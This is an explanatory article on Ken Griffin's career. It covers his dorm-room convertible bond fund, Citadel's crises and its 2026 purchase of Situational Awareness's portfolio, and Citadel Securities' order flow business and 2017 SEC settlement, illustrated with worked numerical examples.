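# Ken Griffin: From Trading Bonds at Harvard to Running Citadel

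## Trading convertible bonds at Harvard and founding Citadel, 1986 to 1991

Kenneth C. Griffin is an American investor who founded Citadel, a hedge fund firm that managed about $67 billion at the start of 2026. He is still its chief executive. According to the Milken Institute, he is also the non-executive chairman of Citadel Securities, a separate company that trades shares, bonds and options with its own capital. He began in 1987 as a Harvard sophomore, with a telephone, a personal computer and $265,000 from friends and family.

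A hedge fund is a private investment fund for wealthy people and institutions. In 2005 Chicago magazine put the usual minimum investment at more than $1 million. Regulators restrict hedge funds less than the mutual funds that ordinary savers buy. A hedge fund manager may, for example, sell short, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back later to return to the lender. The seller profits if the price falls and loses if it rises. The manager may also use leverage, which means borrowing money to buy more assets than the investors' capital would cover. Before interest, a fund with $1 of capital and $4 of assets gains 20 percent on its capital when the assets rise by 5 percent and loses 20 percent when they fall by 5 percent.

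### Two put options

Griffin grew up mostly in Boca Raton, Florida, where he taught himself to program and sold educational software while in high school. When he entered Harvard in the fall of 1986, he had never traded a financial asset, he told the financier David Rubenstein in the PBS interview *Ken Griffin* (2021). That winter he read a Forbes article by Gretchen Morgenson on Home Shopping Network, a television retailer whose shares had risen about 500 percent since the company went public. Morgenson thought the stock was a fad. Griffin agreed and bought two put contracts.

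A put option gives its holder the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a set date, so it gains value as the share falls. Within days the stock dropped by 30 or 40 percent. The usual figure for Griffin's profit is about $5,000, though his own memory has varied. Duke University's podcast summary *The Wisdom of Kenneth Griffin CEO of Citadel* (2024) reports him recalling $2,000 or $3,000.

The sale stayed with Griffin. The market maker, a professional who stood ready to buy and sell these options all day, paid him $50 less than the puts' intrinsic value. A hypothetical example shows how the market maker could earn that $50 without risk. Suppose a put allows its holder to sell a share for $40 when the share trades at $30, giving the put an intrinsic value of $10. A market maker who buys the put for $9.75 can buy the share for $30, use the put to sell it for $40, and keep 25 cents. On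 two contracts of 100 shares each, that comes to $50.

Griffin's broker explained that dealers make money from this gap, the bid-ask spread, by buying at one price and selling at a slightly higher one. The explanation irritated him. He later called the sale, with some hedging, the most defining moment of his career, because it led him to learn how to price options.

Griffin spent hundreds of hours in the Harvard Business School library and worked through the standard theory up to the Black-Scholes model. The model calculates a fair price for an option from the share price, the share's volatility, the interest rate and the time left until the option expires. While leafing through a Standard & Poor's stock guide, he found an appendix of convertible bond prices. The holder of a convertible bond may exchange it for a fixed number of the issuing company's shares, so it is in effect a loan with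 an option attached. Griffin compared the bond prices with the share prices and thought some of them were inconsistent.

He called First Boston, an investment bank, to ask about it. In a recorded speech, *Ken Griffin From Starting a Hedge Fund in His Dorm Room* (2018), he recalled that Doug Snyder, a broker at the bank, told him its clients did not do this trade, but the bank did it with its own money. This prompted Griffin to start building a pricing model.

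Vickers (2007), in *Citadel's Griffin*, reported a later dispute over who wrote the software. Rush Simonson, a computer salesman who had known Griffin as a teenager, sued in June 2006. He claimed that he had developed the program at the center of a convertible bond business the two ran during Griffin's Harvard years, and that Citadel grew out of it. He dropped the case the following January, and no court ruled on his claim about the program. Griffin confirmed that the two had been partners, but he and Citadel said that the partnerships had legally ended and that there was no settlement.

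### How convertible arbitrage works

Convertible arbitrage means buying a convertible bond that looks too cheap and selling the same company's shares short, so most of the share-price risk cancels out. The numbers below are illustrative.

A convertible bond costs $950, and its holder may exchange it for 20 shares. The shares trade at $45, so they are worth $900 in total. The buyer pays the extra $50 because the bond is safer than the shares, since the company owes interest and principal whatever happens to its stock. The trader buys the bond, borrows 12 shares and sells them.

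If the share price falls to $35, 20 shares would lose $200, but the bond loses only $100 and trades at $850 because the promise of repayment supports its price. The 12 borrowed shares each cost $10 less to buy back, a gain of $120, so the trader is $20 ahead.

If the share price rises to $55 instead, the bond climbs to $1,100, because it is worth at least the 20 shares it converts into. The bond gains $150 and the short sale loses $120, so the trader makes $30.

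The result depends on the number of shares sold short:

| Shares sold short | Share falls to $35, bond to $850 | Share rises to $55, bond to $1,100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | –$100 | +$150 |
| 12 | +$20 | +$30 |
| 18 | +$80 | –$30 |

With N shares short, the trader makes 10N – 100 dollars if the stock falls and 150 – 10N dollars if it rises. Both amounts are positive when N is between 10 and 15. Someone who holds the bond and shorts 18 shares makes money if the stock falls but loses money if it rises, which traders call leaning short.

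Both gains in the middle row depend on a large move in the share price, so they are not free money. If the share stays at $45 for a year, the trader collects the bond's interest but pays to borrow the shares and owes the lender any dividends on them. The option inside the bond also loses value as its time runs out. If the bond is fairly priced, these costs would on average offset the gains from large moves. To profit on average, the trader must therefore buy the bond for less than its fair price, and needs a model to estimate that price.

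It also needs fresh prices for both securities, because an apparent gap between a bond and a share may only mean that one quote is an hour old. The trader also has to keep adjusting the hedge, shorting more shares as the share price rises, because the bond then behaves more like 20 shares, and buying some back as the price falls.

The $850 is the least certain number in the example. It holds only if lenders still trust the company after its shares have lost more than a fifth of their value, and if somebody still wants to buy an obscure bond. If the bond drops to $780 instead, the trader who is short 12 shares loses $50, while the trader who is short 18 still makes $10. A trader who doubts the model's downside estimate therefore has a reason to short more shares than the model calls for, even with no view on where the market is going.

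In a Stanford interview that McDowell (2025) published, Griffin said such bonds were mispriced because mathematics and programming, which he happened to enjoy, were scarce in finance at the time. He said that Wall Street distrusted quantitative methods, and that the work his firm did on pricing derivatives in the late 1980s and early 1990s is now an early chapter in the textbooks.

### A fund in Cabot House

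Griffin raised the money in Florida in the summer between his freshman and sophomore years. He was explaining his model to a broker friend at a bank in Palm Beach when a retiree named Saul Golkin walked in, listened for about twenty minutes, and said on his way to lunch that he was in for 50. The friend had to explain to Griffin that this meant $50,000. Griffin's grandmother also invested. In total, he raised $265,000 for a limited partnership called Convertible Hedge Fund #1, which he says he started with two friends.

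Harvard forbade students to run businesses on campus. Griffin lobbied the staff of Cabot House, his dormitory, and they decided that a Florida partnership counted as an off-campus activity. He had also asked for a single room so that he would not annoy a roommate every day.

Before the internet, a satellite dish was one of the few ways to get live share prices in a bedroom, and Griffin persuaded Cabot House to let him have one. Accounts differ on where it was. Julian Chang, then the house's senior tutor, recalled in 2001 that it hung outside a third-floor window, and Vickers also placed it outside the room. Griffin told PBS that he put it on the roof, threw the cable over the side of the building and pulled it in through a window. The Harvard Crimson, in 2014, also placed it on the roof, but said that maintenance staff had installed it and that the room was on the second floor. Chang's recollection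 is the earliest of these, but the roof seems more likely because Griffin had to get the cable to his desk and has said "roof" more than once. The dish's location doesn't affect the account of his trading, but the disagreement is a reason for caution about the sources for these years, which are mostly the memories of Griffin and people who liked him, told after he had become rich.

Griffin also had to find shares to borrow so that he could sell them short. The main lenders were the stock loan departments of the big Wall Street firms, which had little reason to deal with such a small account. He visited them to introduce himself and emphasized that he was a student trading from his dormitory. Some agreed to lend him shares.

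### October 1987

On October 19, 1987, US share prices fell by more than a fifth. Griffin's fund was only weeks old. He told PBS that he had launched it in September, which fits with raising the money over the summer. Some later biographies say the fund started days after his nineteenth birthday, October 15, which would leave almost no time before the crash. This version probably comes from a misreading of a sentence in Chicago magazine's *Billionaire Ken Griffin* (2011), which says that the crash came days after his birthday.

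The fund made money that day because Griffin was heavily short. He told Rubenstein that he felt confident about how his portfolio would behave in a rising market but very unsure about a falling one, where he found the mathematics "much more nebulous." So he had sold more stock short than his rough calculations called for, which follows the logic of the $850 bond. Outside investors saw a teenager who had made money in the crash and took him for a genius, but Griffin called himself "boy lucky."

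Griffin explained it slightly differently in *Ken Griffin From Starting a Hedge Fund in His Dorm Room*, saying he did not see the crash coming but had built a portfolio that would benefit from volatile markets. Both explanations can be true, and neither involves a forecast. A properly hedged convertible gains from a big move in either direction ($20 in the example), and the extra short position raises the gain to $80 if the move is downward. If the market had jumped in October 1987, the same caution would have lost him money, as the –$30 in the table shows.

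Griffin still deserves some credit for good risk management at eighteen. He knew which half of his model he trusted less, and he chose to err where a mistake would lose little money. But the fund had been trading for only about a month, too short a time to establish a meaningful record, and most of its appeal to investors came from a single day in October.

Griffin quickly raised $750,000 for Convertible Hedge Fund #2, which brought the two funds to roughly the $1 million he remembers managing in college. His returns over the next two years were in the high teens. He wrote his economics thesis on how mergers affect a company's bondholders and finished his degree in three years, in 1989.

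Griffin wanted to work in private equity, buying whole companies and reshaping them, rather than run a hedge fund. He hoped to go straight on to Harvard Business School, but the school told him to come back after two years of work.

### Frank Meyer and the start of Citadel

Griffin considered joining III, a hedge fund in Palm Beach. Its co-founder Justin Adams, who shared a lawyer with Griffin, instead introduced him to Frank Meyer in Chicago. Meyer ran Glenwood, which chose hedge fund managers to invest its clients' money. Opalesque.TV (2010) dates Meyer's first fund of hedge funds to 1973.

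Meyer offered Griffin a trial trading a small pool of Glenwood's money. If he did well, he could leave and start his own firm with Meyer as his partner, and if not, he could go back to business school. Griffin said at Stanford that Meyer thought anyone who could do all this from a college room had to be resourceful. Most of Griffin's friends were heading for New York, where Glenwood also had a polished, well-dressed partner. Griffin moved to Chicago instead, partly because he trusted Meyer, who reminded him of a high school physics teacher.

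According to MoneyWeek's *Ken Griffin*, the $1 million pool grew to $1.7 million in less than a year, which matches the 70 percent return that most accounts give. Vickers says Griffin chose the name Citadel because it suggested strength in volatile times.

Accounts differ on the dates and the opening sum. In the common version, Griffin began trading Meyer's $1 million in 1989 and founded Citadel in November 1990 with $4.6 million from investors. Chicago magazine printed that month and sum in 2005, and Griffin gave the same month in his recorded speech. The earliest long profile of him, published in 2001, places the events about a year later. In that account, the trial account opened in September 1990, and Meyer introduced Griffin to Glenwood's clients only after a year of 70 percent returns. The clients put $18 million into a fund called Wellington Partners.

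The 2001 chronology is the earliest, but it may still be wrong. According to the same profile, the firm had operated for almost eleven years by September 2001, which suggests it started in late 1990. Citadel's funds made 43 percent in 1991, which is hard to reconcile with a trial account making 70 percent over much the same months, though fees and borrowing could explain some of the difference. The headcounts also differ, since Avery, in *Ken Griffin*, describes a three-man convertible arbitrage shop in 1990, while the $18 million fund in the 2001 profile opened with five people.

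The simplest reading is that these are two stages of the same launch. On this reading, Griffin set up the firm with two colleagues and $4.6 million in November 1990, just after he turned 22, and the fund reached $18 million in 1991 after Meyer gave him access to his clients. This inference doesn't explain the 2001 dating of the trial account. Opalesque.TV, which interviewed Meyer, also dates the $1 million to 1990. Perhaps Meyer's money arrived some months after Griffin did.

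Meyer's introductions probably helped Griffin more than his million dollars did. Griffin disliked selling, and he has said that Meyer's reputation and willingness to vouch for him were vital in raising money from people who had no other reason to trust a 22-year-old. Meyer kept a cheap plaque behind his desk with the message that if everyone is going to eat, someone has to sell. When he retired and offered Griffin anything in his office, Griffin asked for the plaque.

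The firm rented 3,000 square feet in Chicago's Loop and traded American convertibles by day and Japanese convertibles and warrants by night. A warrant is a long-dated option to buy new shares from the company that issues them, and traders price it with the same kind of model they use for convertibles. Griffin could not hire Wall Street veterans, so he hired graduates and interns, paid them more than the banks did, and gave them large responsibilities early. He had to let them make decisions because he could not cover markets around the clock himself. Former employees remember an abrasive boss who made traders defend every detail of their positions, and many of them left. Meyer advised him not to stake the firm on a single strategy, but convertibles were still profitable, returning a further 40 percent in 1992.

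## Keeping a leveraged hedge fund alive through market panics

A fund that buys underpriced bonds with borrowed money can fail even if it is right about their value, because prices may fall further before they recover. If lenders or investors ask for their money back in the meantime, the fund has to sell while prices are low.

Suppose investors put $1 into a fund that borrows $6 and so holds $7 of assets. If the assets fall by 8 percent, the fund loses 56 cents, or 56 percent of its capital. The remaining 44 cents support $6.44 of assets, so leverage has risen from 7 to 1 to almost 15 to 1, although the fund has bought nothing. Lenders respond to such losses with margin calls, which are demands for more cash or collateral. To get back to 7 to 1, the fund has to sell $3.36 of assets, more than half of what it owns. If prices then recover completely, it ends up with 71 cents, whereas it would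 have had its whole dollar back if it had been able to keep the assets.

The example uses round numbers for illustration. Citadel was also leveraged about 7 to 1 in 2008, and its largest funds lost a similar share of their capital. But they lost it over several months and on many kinds of assets, so the example does not reconstruct those losses.

Investors can start the same process even when a fund has lost nothing. The economists Mitchell and Pulvino explain that investors who know a fund's trades are good may still sensibly withdraw their money if they expect other investors to leave or banks to charge the fund more for its loans. Selling then leads to more selling, and the assets that are hardest to sell fall the most in price.

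### What Griffin built after 1994

In 1994, the Federal Reserve raised interest rates six times, and Askin Capital, a fund that held mortgage bonds, collapsed two months after the first increase. Other funds lost heavily. Citadel was flat for the year, but investors withdrew a third of its capital, Griffin recalled in *Lifetime achievement award* (2021), an interview with the trade publication Risk.net. Most of Citadel's money came from funds of funds that had promised their own clients monthly withdrawals. When those clients wanted cash, the funds of funds took it from any manager who could pay. Citadel's trades could take months or years to work out, and Griffin thought his career might be ending because other people had lost money.

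Griffin's remedy was a lock-up, which stops investors from withdrawing money for a set time. Few investors would have agreed to one just after 1994, so he waited until he had four more years of results. Investors could then either commit for at least two years or keep the right to leave each quarter, for a charge paid to the fund. Some told him to "go pound sand" and left. The new terms took effect on August 1, 1998.

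He also changed how Citadel borrowed. Most hedge funds get their loans and borrowed shares from a prime broker, a department of a large bank. Griffin thought this dangerous and expensive, according to *Meet Ken Griffin* (Lux, 2001). In June 1998 he hired John DiRocco from a rival fund to build an in-house stock-lending desk, which borrowed shares directly from big investors such as Vanguard. This also kept Citadel's more sensitive short sales hidden from Wall Street. DiRocco's staff graded more than 60 banks and brokers on 20 factors, including what they charged for hard-to-find securities and which assets they would lend against. In 2000 Citadel became the first hedge fund firm with public credit ratings from Standard & Poor's and Fitch, and its investment-grade rating lowered its borrowing costs.

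By 2001 the firm ran 15 strategies. In this multi-strategy structure, gains in one market can cover losses in another, and the manager can move capital to wherever prices look best. Citadel tied most traders' pay more to the firm's results than to their own. But the firm was less diversified than 15 strategies would suggest. Investors told Lux that about 85 percent of recent profits came from convertible bonds, takeovers and other corporate events, and convertibles and similar trades alone brought in more than half. The firm still used leverage of three to six times on its stock positions, which a Standard & Poor's analyst considered reasonable after allowing for positions that offset each other.

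Citadel's investors paid for all this directly. The firm charged its operating expenses to the funds instead of taking the usual flat management fee of 1 percent a year, and these expenses came to more than 3 percent. A 1 percent fee would probably not have covered a staff of 350, most of whom did not trade. The arrangement also moved the risk of overspending from Griffin to his clients, who accepted it as long as returns after costs stayed high.

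The lock-ups were tested within weeks, when Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998. Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a large and highly leveraged hedge fund, lost 90 percent of its capital before its banks took control. Citadel finished the year up 30.5 percent and was one of the few buyers when other funds had to sell bonds. The lock-ups were only part of the reason Citadel did well. David Bunning, who ran convertible trading, had thought credit was too cheap, and Citadel had been cutting its positions before the crisis. Griffin had wanted to profit from the next panic as well as survive it. He told Lux that "if you're Avis, and the lights suddenly go off at Hertz," you should be able to make a lot of money.

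Griffin admired how long LTCM had held out, and he interviewed more than a dozen of its former employees to learn how it had done so. They had arranged fixed-term loans and negotiated the small print of their contracts. A standard derivatives contract may let a dealer close out its trades with a fund if the fund's value drops by a certain amount within a set period. A badly drafted lending agreement may treat the late delivery of a Treasury bond, a routine mishap, as a default. Griffin tried to get such clauses out of Citadel's contracts.

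### The losses of 2008

Citadel's main funds lost money for six months in a row, starting in July 2008. According to Tremendous' *when citadel almost died* (2021), Griffin bought convertible bonds that had already dropped in price, as he had done in earlier panics, but the bonds dropped further.

After the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on September 15, some of Citadel's hedges stopped working. *Negative Exposure* (Rose-Smith, 2008) reported that the firm had protected many of its corporate bonds with credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. Normally the swap gains roughly what the bond loses. But traders now doubted that the banks that had sold the swaps could pay. Bonds also tie up cash, which was scarce, so they fell further than the swaps rose.

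*Citadel Hedge Fund Down for the Year* reported that Griffin told investors September was the "single worst month, by far, in the history of Citadel" and blamed "regulatory changes driven more by populism than policy." He probably meant the temporary US ban on shorting financial companies' shares, which took away the short side of convertible arbitrage. Rumors spread that Citadel was about to fail, and Griffin held a conference call to describe its cash position and performance. The rumors stopped within days, according to Fortune (2009), but CNN Money reported that the main funds fell another 13 percent in November and about 9 percent more by Christmas.

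In December 2008 Citadel suspended withdrawals from its two largest funds, the flagship Wellington and its sister fund Kensington, for about ten months. Investors had asked for $1.2 billion, or 12 percent of the funds' assets, and the funds were down 49.5 percent for the year, according to Bloomberg's *Citadel stops withdrawals from two hedge funds*. They finished 2008 down about 55 percent, while the average hedge fund lost 19 percent.

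Investors complained that they had lost half their money with a manager who called himself careful, and now could not withdraw the rest, even if they had bills to pay. Griffin acknowledged this in his letter and wrote that the firm had "not made this decision lightly."

The argument for barring withdrawals is that paying investors who leave hurts those who stay. A fund with 7 to 1 leverage that pays out $1.2 billion has to sell about $8.4 billion of assets to keep its leverage from rising. Citadel may have cut its leverage by December, so the real figure was probably lower, but even a few billion dollars of forced sales would have been costly in that market. Other firms, including Fortress and Tudor, limited withdrawals for the same reason. The investors who had to stay benefited when Citadel's funds gained 62 percent in 2009, but nobody could have promised them that in December 2008. Griffin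 was also not a neutral judge of whether to bar withdrawals, because his firm's survival depended on the decision.

A fund that loses 55 percent and then gains 62 percent is still about 27 percent below where it started. The table uses the yearly returns that City AM's *Hedge giant Citadel soars to 25pc return* and Institutional Investor's *citadel way ahead of the 2011 pack* (2012) reported for the main funds.

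| Year | Return | Value of $100 held since the end of 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | –55% | $45 |
| 2009 | +62% | $73 |
| 2010 | +11% | $81 |
| 2011 | +20.4% | $98 |

The funds then rose about 2.5 percent in the first days of 2012, almost exactly enough to close the gap. Herbst-Bayliss (2012) reported that they passed their high-water marks on January 17. A high-water mark is the highest value an investor's stake has reached, and a fund usually cannot charge performance fees until the stake returns to that value. The recovery took about three years from the end of 2008, or three and a half from the first losing month. Anyone who left when the funds first allowed withdrawals again took a permanent loss.

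Griffin has accepted the blame. He told his staff in 2009 that "we showed a level of human fallibility," according to The Wall Street Journal's *A Hedge-Fund King Comes Under Siege*, and he later said he had not understood how precarious the banking system was. He also thinks the contract terms he copied from LTCM saved the firm. He told Risk.net that with the market-standard terms many rivals used, "you and I wouldn't be having this conversation today." This is plausible, because lenders who could easily withdraw would have had every reason to do so in October 2008. But it is his own explanation, and according to Tremendous, regulators also gave the firm some help.

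After 2008, Citadel added several funds that each followed a single strategy. Clients could choose which strategies to invest in, and Citadel benefited too, because a new fund has no old losses to make up before it can charge performance fees. Institutional Investor's *Embattled Citadel* (2009) described Griffin raising money for new funds while the firm struggled to keep its existing clients.

Citadel also paid more attention to losses that its pricing models might miss. By 2015 it was testing its positions against more than 500 imagined disasters. In 2022 its stock pickers were supposed to cancel out market-wide risks and earn money only on the differences between companies, according to *Hedge fund of the year* (2023). Griffin said on a podcast in June 2026 that no manager can prepare for every extreme event, but that a manager should know the worst case and ask, "Can I tolerate that loss?"

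### Buying from forced sellers

A seller who has to meet a margin call by tomorrow cannot wait for the best price. Selling a large portfolio piece by piece on the open market takes days, and prices fall as other traders notice. The seller may do better to sell everything to one buyer at a discount. The buyer will ask for that discount because few others can examine thousands of positions overnight and pay at once. A buyer who pays $90 for shares trading at $100 makes 11 percent if prices hold and breaks even if they fall by 10 percent.

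A fund that buys during a panic needs funding that will outlast it, or the fund may be forced to sell too. Citadel had such funding in 1998. When Griffin bought convertibles in July 2008, Citadel's funding turned out to be less durable than he thought.

In 2006, the hedge fund Amaranth Advisors lost $6.4 billion on natural gas, and Citadel and the bank JPMorgan Chase took over its energy positions. The next year, Citadel bought much of the credit portfolio of Sowood Capital, another failing fund. Citadel also invested in Melvin Capital in 2021. Melvin closed a year later, though Citadel reportedly avoided a loss, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel’s crisis investing playbook back in focus after AI hedge fund rescue*.

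### The Situational Awareness purchase

The most recent forced seller was Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner founded in 2024. He borrowed heavily to buy shares in AI industry suppliers, such as the cloud company CoreWeave and the memory chip maker SK Hynix, and he shorted traditional software companies. The fund gained about 439 percent in the first half of 2026 and managed $45 billion in early July, according to 杨 in *抄底Situational Awareness后，Citadel旗舰基金单月急涨6%*.

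Then AI shares fell sharply, and the fund lost 67 percent in July. Its lenders made margin calls. On Wednesday, July 29, people acting for the fund phoned investors to offer some of its shares in the AI company Anthropic at a 20 percent discount, with a 12-hour deadline. Dina (2026) reports in *Situational Awareness sold its Anthropic stake at a 20% discount* that one of the investors, David Mann, concluded from the call that Aschenbrenner was being forced to sell.

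Citadel had heard similar rumors. Griffin spoke to Aschenbrenner and then stayed up all night with his co-chief investment officer, chief operating officer, head of equity quantitative research and chief legal officer, going through the fund's positions and estimating how easily they could sell each one, according to Herbst-Bayliss, Saini and Sen of Reuters. By Thursday, less than 24 hours after the first contact, Citadel had outbid the trading firm Jane Street and the hedge fund Millennium and agreed to buy most of a $16 billion portfolio of listed shares at a discount of about 10 percent. Citadel took the part of the portfolio that banks had financed, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel acquires majority of Situational Awareness equity book after big losses* (2026). The deal did not include the Anthropic shares.

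The banks had reason to want a quick sale. Semafor's *High-flying hedge fund sells holdings to Citadel after AI losses* (2026) compared the episode with the 2021 collapse of the investment firm Archegos, when the lenders that sold more slowly took large losses.

Wellington had gained only about 0.45 percent in July before the last week, but it finished the month up 5.9 percent, its best month since 2022. Citadel's equities fund gained about 14 percent and its tactical trading fund about 11 percent, both records, according to The Daily Upside's *Citadel’s Flagship Fund Delivers Standout Gains After Buying Situational’s Distressed Book* (2026).

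These gains probably came from more than the discount. A 10 percent discount on the whole $16 billion portfolio would have been worth $1.6 billion, and Citadel bought only part of it. The firm managed about $71 billion, and if its funds together did as well in that last week as Wellington did, they made almost $4 billion. This is a rough estimate, and other positions may have contributed, but it suggests that much of the profit came from a rebound in the shares. CoreWeave rose 47 percent in five trading days. Citadel's purchase caused part of the rebound, because other traders no longer had to fear a forced sale.

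In August Griffin wrote to investors that Citadel had cut the portfolio's "aggregate risk" by more than 80 percent. It had made almost 100 block trades, which are large sales negotiated with one or a few buyers, worth more than $4 billion. Hedgeweek's *Citadel offloads 80% of Situational Awareness portfolio* reported the cut as a sale of 80 percent of the positions, but Griffin was describing risk, which a fund can also reduce by shorting similar shares. The block trades would cover only about a quarter of a $16 billion portfolio, so much of the reduction must have come from hedges and smaller sales.

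Citadel was mainly betting that margin calls had pushed prices too low. It set out to buy whatever a distressed fund had to sell and got rid of most of the risk within about three weeks, whereas a long-term investor in AI companies would have kept the positions. Griffin did hold a large AI position for a few days and would have lost money if the shares had fallen by much more than 10 percent before he could hedge or sell. Still, the trade is little evidence of what AI companies are worth, and it neither supports nor contradicts his public remarks about an AI bubble. In November Risk.net named Citadel its *Hedge fund of the year* (2026) and noted that the firm had unwound the positions at a profit.

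### Citadel's record

Wellington gained 38.1 percent in 2022, according to TradingView's *Citadel gains in January leading early 2023 hedge fund industry returns* (2023), and Citadel made $16 billion for its clients, then a record annual profit for a hedge fund firm. The profit moved Citadel past Bridgewater to first place in LCH Investments' ranking of managers by the total dollars they have made for investors since opening, after fees. Citadel's total reached $90.4 billion at the end of 2025. A ranking in dollars favors large, old firms, and more than half of Citadel's total dates from 2021 or later, when it had far more money to invest. Percentage returns are a better guide to skill. Risk.net put Wellington's average at 19 percent a year over its first three decades, including 2008.

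At the start of November 2026 Citadel managed about $78 billion, and Wellington was up 15.3 percent for the year through October, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel to return $3.5bn to investors after flagship gains 15.3%* (2026). The firm plans to return about half of the year's profits, probably more than $3.5 billion, after returning about $33 billion between 2017 and 2025. These payouts are voluntary, unlike the 1994 withdrawals that Griffin could not stop, and they keep the funds from growing too large for their strategies.

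## Building Citadel Securities as a market maker

Griffin went into market making in 2002 with his second company, Citadel Securities. The company makes its money from the bid-ask spread, which Griffin had resented paying as a student. It has no fund investors who can ask for their money back in a panic.

In his *Testimony of Kenneth C. Griffin* (2021) to a House of Representatives committee, Griffin said only that he and his partners founded the company that year, so his reasons have to be inferred. The market maker began as a small group alongside the hedge fund, according to *Citadel Securities tops European banks with record $9.7bn trading revenue* (2025). Citadel already had much of what such a group needs, including option-pricing models, fast computers and traders who knew how to hedge. Market making also tends to earn most when prices swing and trading is heavy, which can be a dangerous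 time for a leveraged fund. That may have been part of the plan or a lucky result of it.

Citadel Securities registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of US securities markets, in 2002. It took on small investors' orders later, through a unit for retail brokers' orders that the SEC (2017) dates to late 2005. Griffin also tried to build an investment bank, but gave up by August 2011.

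Citadel and Citadel Securities have separate managers and capital. Peng Zhao, who joined in 2006, has been chief executive of Citadel Securities since 2017, and Jim Esposito, formerly of Goldman Sachs, became its president in 2024. Griffin is the non-executive chairman of Citadel Securities and owns most of both companies.

### From the broker's app to the fill

When a customer of the broker Robinhood places an order to buy stock, it usually doesn't reach a stock exchange. Federal appeals judge Branch (2024) describes the broker's role in *In re January 2021 Short Squeeze Trading Litigation*, and the SEC's order describes the market maker's role.

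1. Robinhood Financial, the company behind the app, passes the order to its sister company Robinhood Securities, which picks a market maker and sends the order there.
2. The market maker receives the name of the security, the number of shares, the type of order and any price limit. It does not learn who the customer is.
3. An algorithm decides whether to take the other side of the trade, which traders call internalizing the order. Otherwise it looks for the shares on an exchange, at another market maker or in a dark pool, a private venue that does not display its orders.
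4. If the market maker internalizes the order, it fills it at the best public quote or slightly better.
5. The trade goes to a clearinghouse, which guarantees that the buyer gets the shares and the seller gets the cash. Until the trade settles, the broker has to leave collateral there.

The market maker makes its money in the fourth step. In a hypothetical example, the best public quotes for a share are $10.00 for sellers and $10.02 for buyers. The market maker buys from one customer at $10.001 and sells to another at $10.019, so each gets a price a tenth of a cent better than the public quote. It earns 1.8 cents on the two trades and pays each customer's broker 0.2 cents a share, which leaves 1.4 cents. The table shows how the 2-cent spread is divided.

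| Who gains | Per share bought and resold | On ten million shares bought and resold |
|---|---|---|
| The two customers | 0.2 cents | $20,000 |
| Their brokers | 0.4 cents | $40,000 |
| The market maker | 1.4 cents | $140,000 |
| Total | 2.0 cents | $200,000 |

The $140,000 has to cover staff, computers, and losses when prices move. If the market maker buys 100,000 shares at $10.001 and both public quotes then drop by 5 cents, it can resell them at only $9.969. After paying the brokers, it has lost $3,600. To earn that back, it has to buy and resell about 257,000 shares while quotes hold steady.

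This risk explains why market makers want small investors' orders. A pension fund selling a million shares will probably push the price down, and whoever buys the first 100,000 loses money. Someone selling 50 shares from a phone usually has no such effect. An exchange's quotes are open to both kinds of seller, so they have to be wide enough to cover losses from trading with the large ones. A market maker that receives only retail orders can offer slightly better prices.

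The market maker's price was better than the $10.02 a customer would have paid by sending the order to an exchange and taking the displayed price. But a patient buyer could have posted a bid of $10.01 on the exchange, at the risk of missing the trade if the price rose first. If a seller had accepted the bid, the buyer would have saved 0.9 cents a share compared with the market maker's price, or 90 cents on 100 shares. Large online brokers charged about $5 to $7 in commission for the same trade until 2019.

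### The dispute over payment for order flow

The $40,000 in the table is payment for order flow. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, Citadel Securities (2021) described this payment as a fee that some brokers charge market makers. The firm added that it also fills orders for brokers that charge nothing. Critics say the payment buys access to customers.

Griffin told Congress that these payments are a key reason small investors can trade for little or no commission. Brokers have a legal duty to seek the best execution for their customers, so in principle they may not simply send orders to whoever pays most. In the example, everyone gets a better price than the public quote and nobody pays a commission.

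The first objection is that the broker has a conflict of interest. A market maker spends the same amount whether it pays the broker 0.3 cents and gives the customer no price improvement, or pays the broker 0.2 and gives the customer 0.1, and few customers would notice the difference. Robinhood depended heavily on such payments. In a lawsuit that Branch summarizes, investors alleged that the payments made up 60 to 70 percent of Robinhood's revenue, and that Citadel Securities alone supplied 34 percent of its total revenue in 2020. According to the law firm Carlton Fields, Gary Gensler, then SEC chair, raised the conflict with a Senate committee in September 2021 and had earlier said that a ban was "on the table."

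A second objection is that market makers may make the public quote worse, and therefore easier to beat. If they take the safest orders away from the exchanges, the remaining orders are riskier to trade against, and exchange quotes may widen to compensate. In January 2021, wholesale market makers internalized about 80 percent of the off-exchange trades in GameStop, a video game retailer, and three firms handled 88 percent of that business by value, according to Shacknews' *SEC issues GameStop (GME) report on what happened in January 2021*.

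The second objection is harder to answer than the first. Regulators can check whether a broker's customers got good prices compared with other brokers' customers, but nobody can observe what the public quotes would be if all those orders went to exchanges. Griffin's claim that small investors pay less than they used to is convincing, but it does not show whether they could pay even less. The payments have continued for both shares and options, and Global Trading's *The weekly news digest* lists Robinhood and Schwab as the largest recipients for options.

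### The 2017 settlement

In January 2017 Citadel Securities agreed to pay $22.7 million to settle SEC charges over two algorithms, FastFill and SmartProvide, which it had used between late 2007 and January 2010. It neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Both algorithms relied on the difference between two sources of prices. Exchanges send their best quotes to a central processor, which combines them into the public quote. They also sell direct feeds, which arrive a few thousandths of a second sooner and include orders for fewer than 100 shares. Citadel Securities bought some of these feeds, so it could see prices that were missing from the public quote.

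FastFill acted when a direct feed showed a better price than the public quote. For example, if the public offer was $10.01 and a direct feed showed shares for sale at $10.00, it immediately sold to the customer based on the $10.01 price. The customer often got a small discount, but it was frequently less than the one-cent difference. For under 7 percent of the shares, the company simultaneously sent its own order to try to get the better price for itself, and it succeeded at least partly about 55 percent of the time.

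SmartProvide applied in the opposite situation. If the public offer was $10.01 but a direct feed showed $10.02, it displayed a bid at, say, $10.00 for up to five seconds and waited for a seller instead of buying at $10.01. This worked for about 18 percent of the shares, and those customers saved at least a cent a share. Some of the others got a worse price than they would have without the wait.

The company's offense was telling brokers that a market order buys at the best offer currently available, which was misleading given how the algorithms worked. The SEC did not object to the algorithms themselves. The law the company broke requires only negligence, so the SEC did not have to prove intent to deceive.

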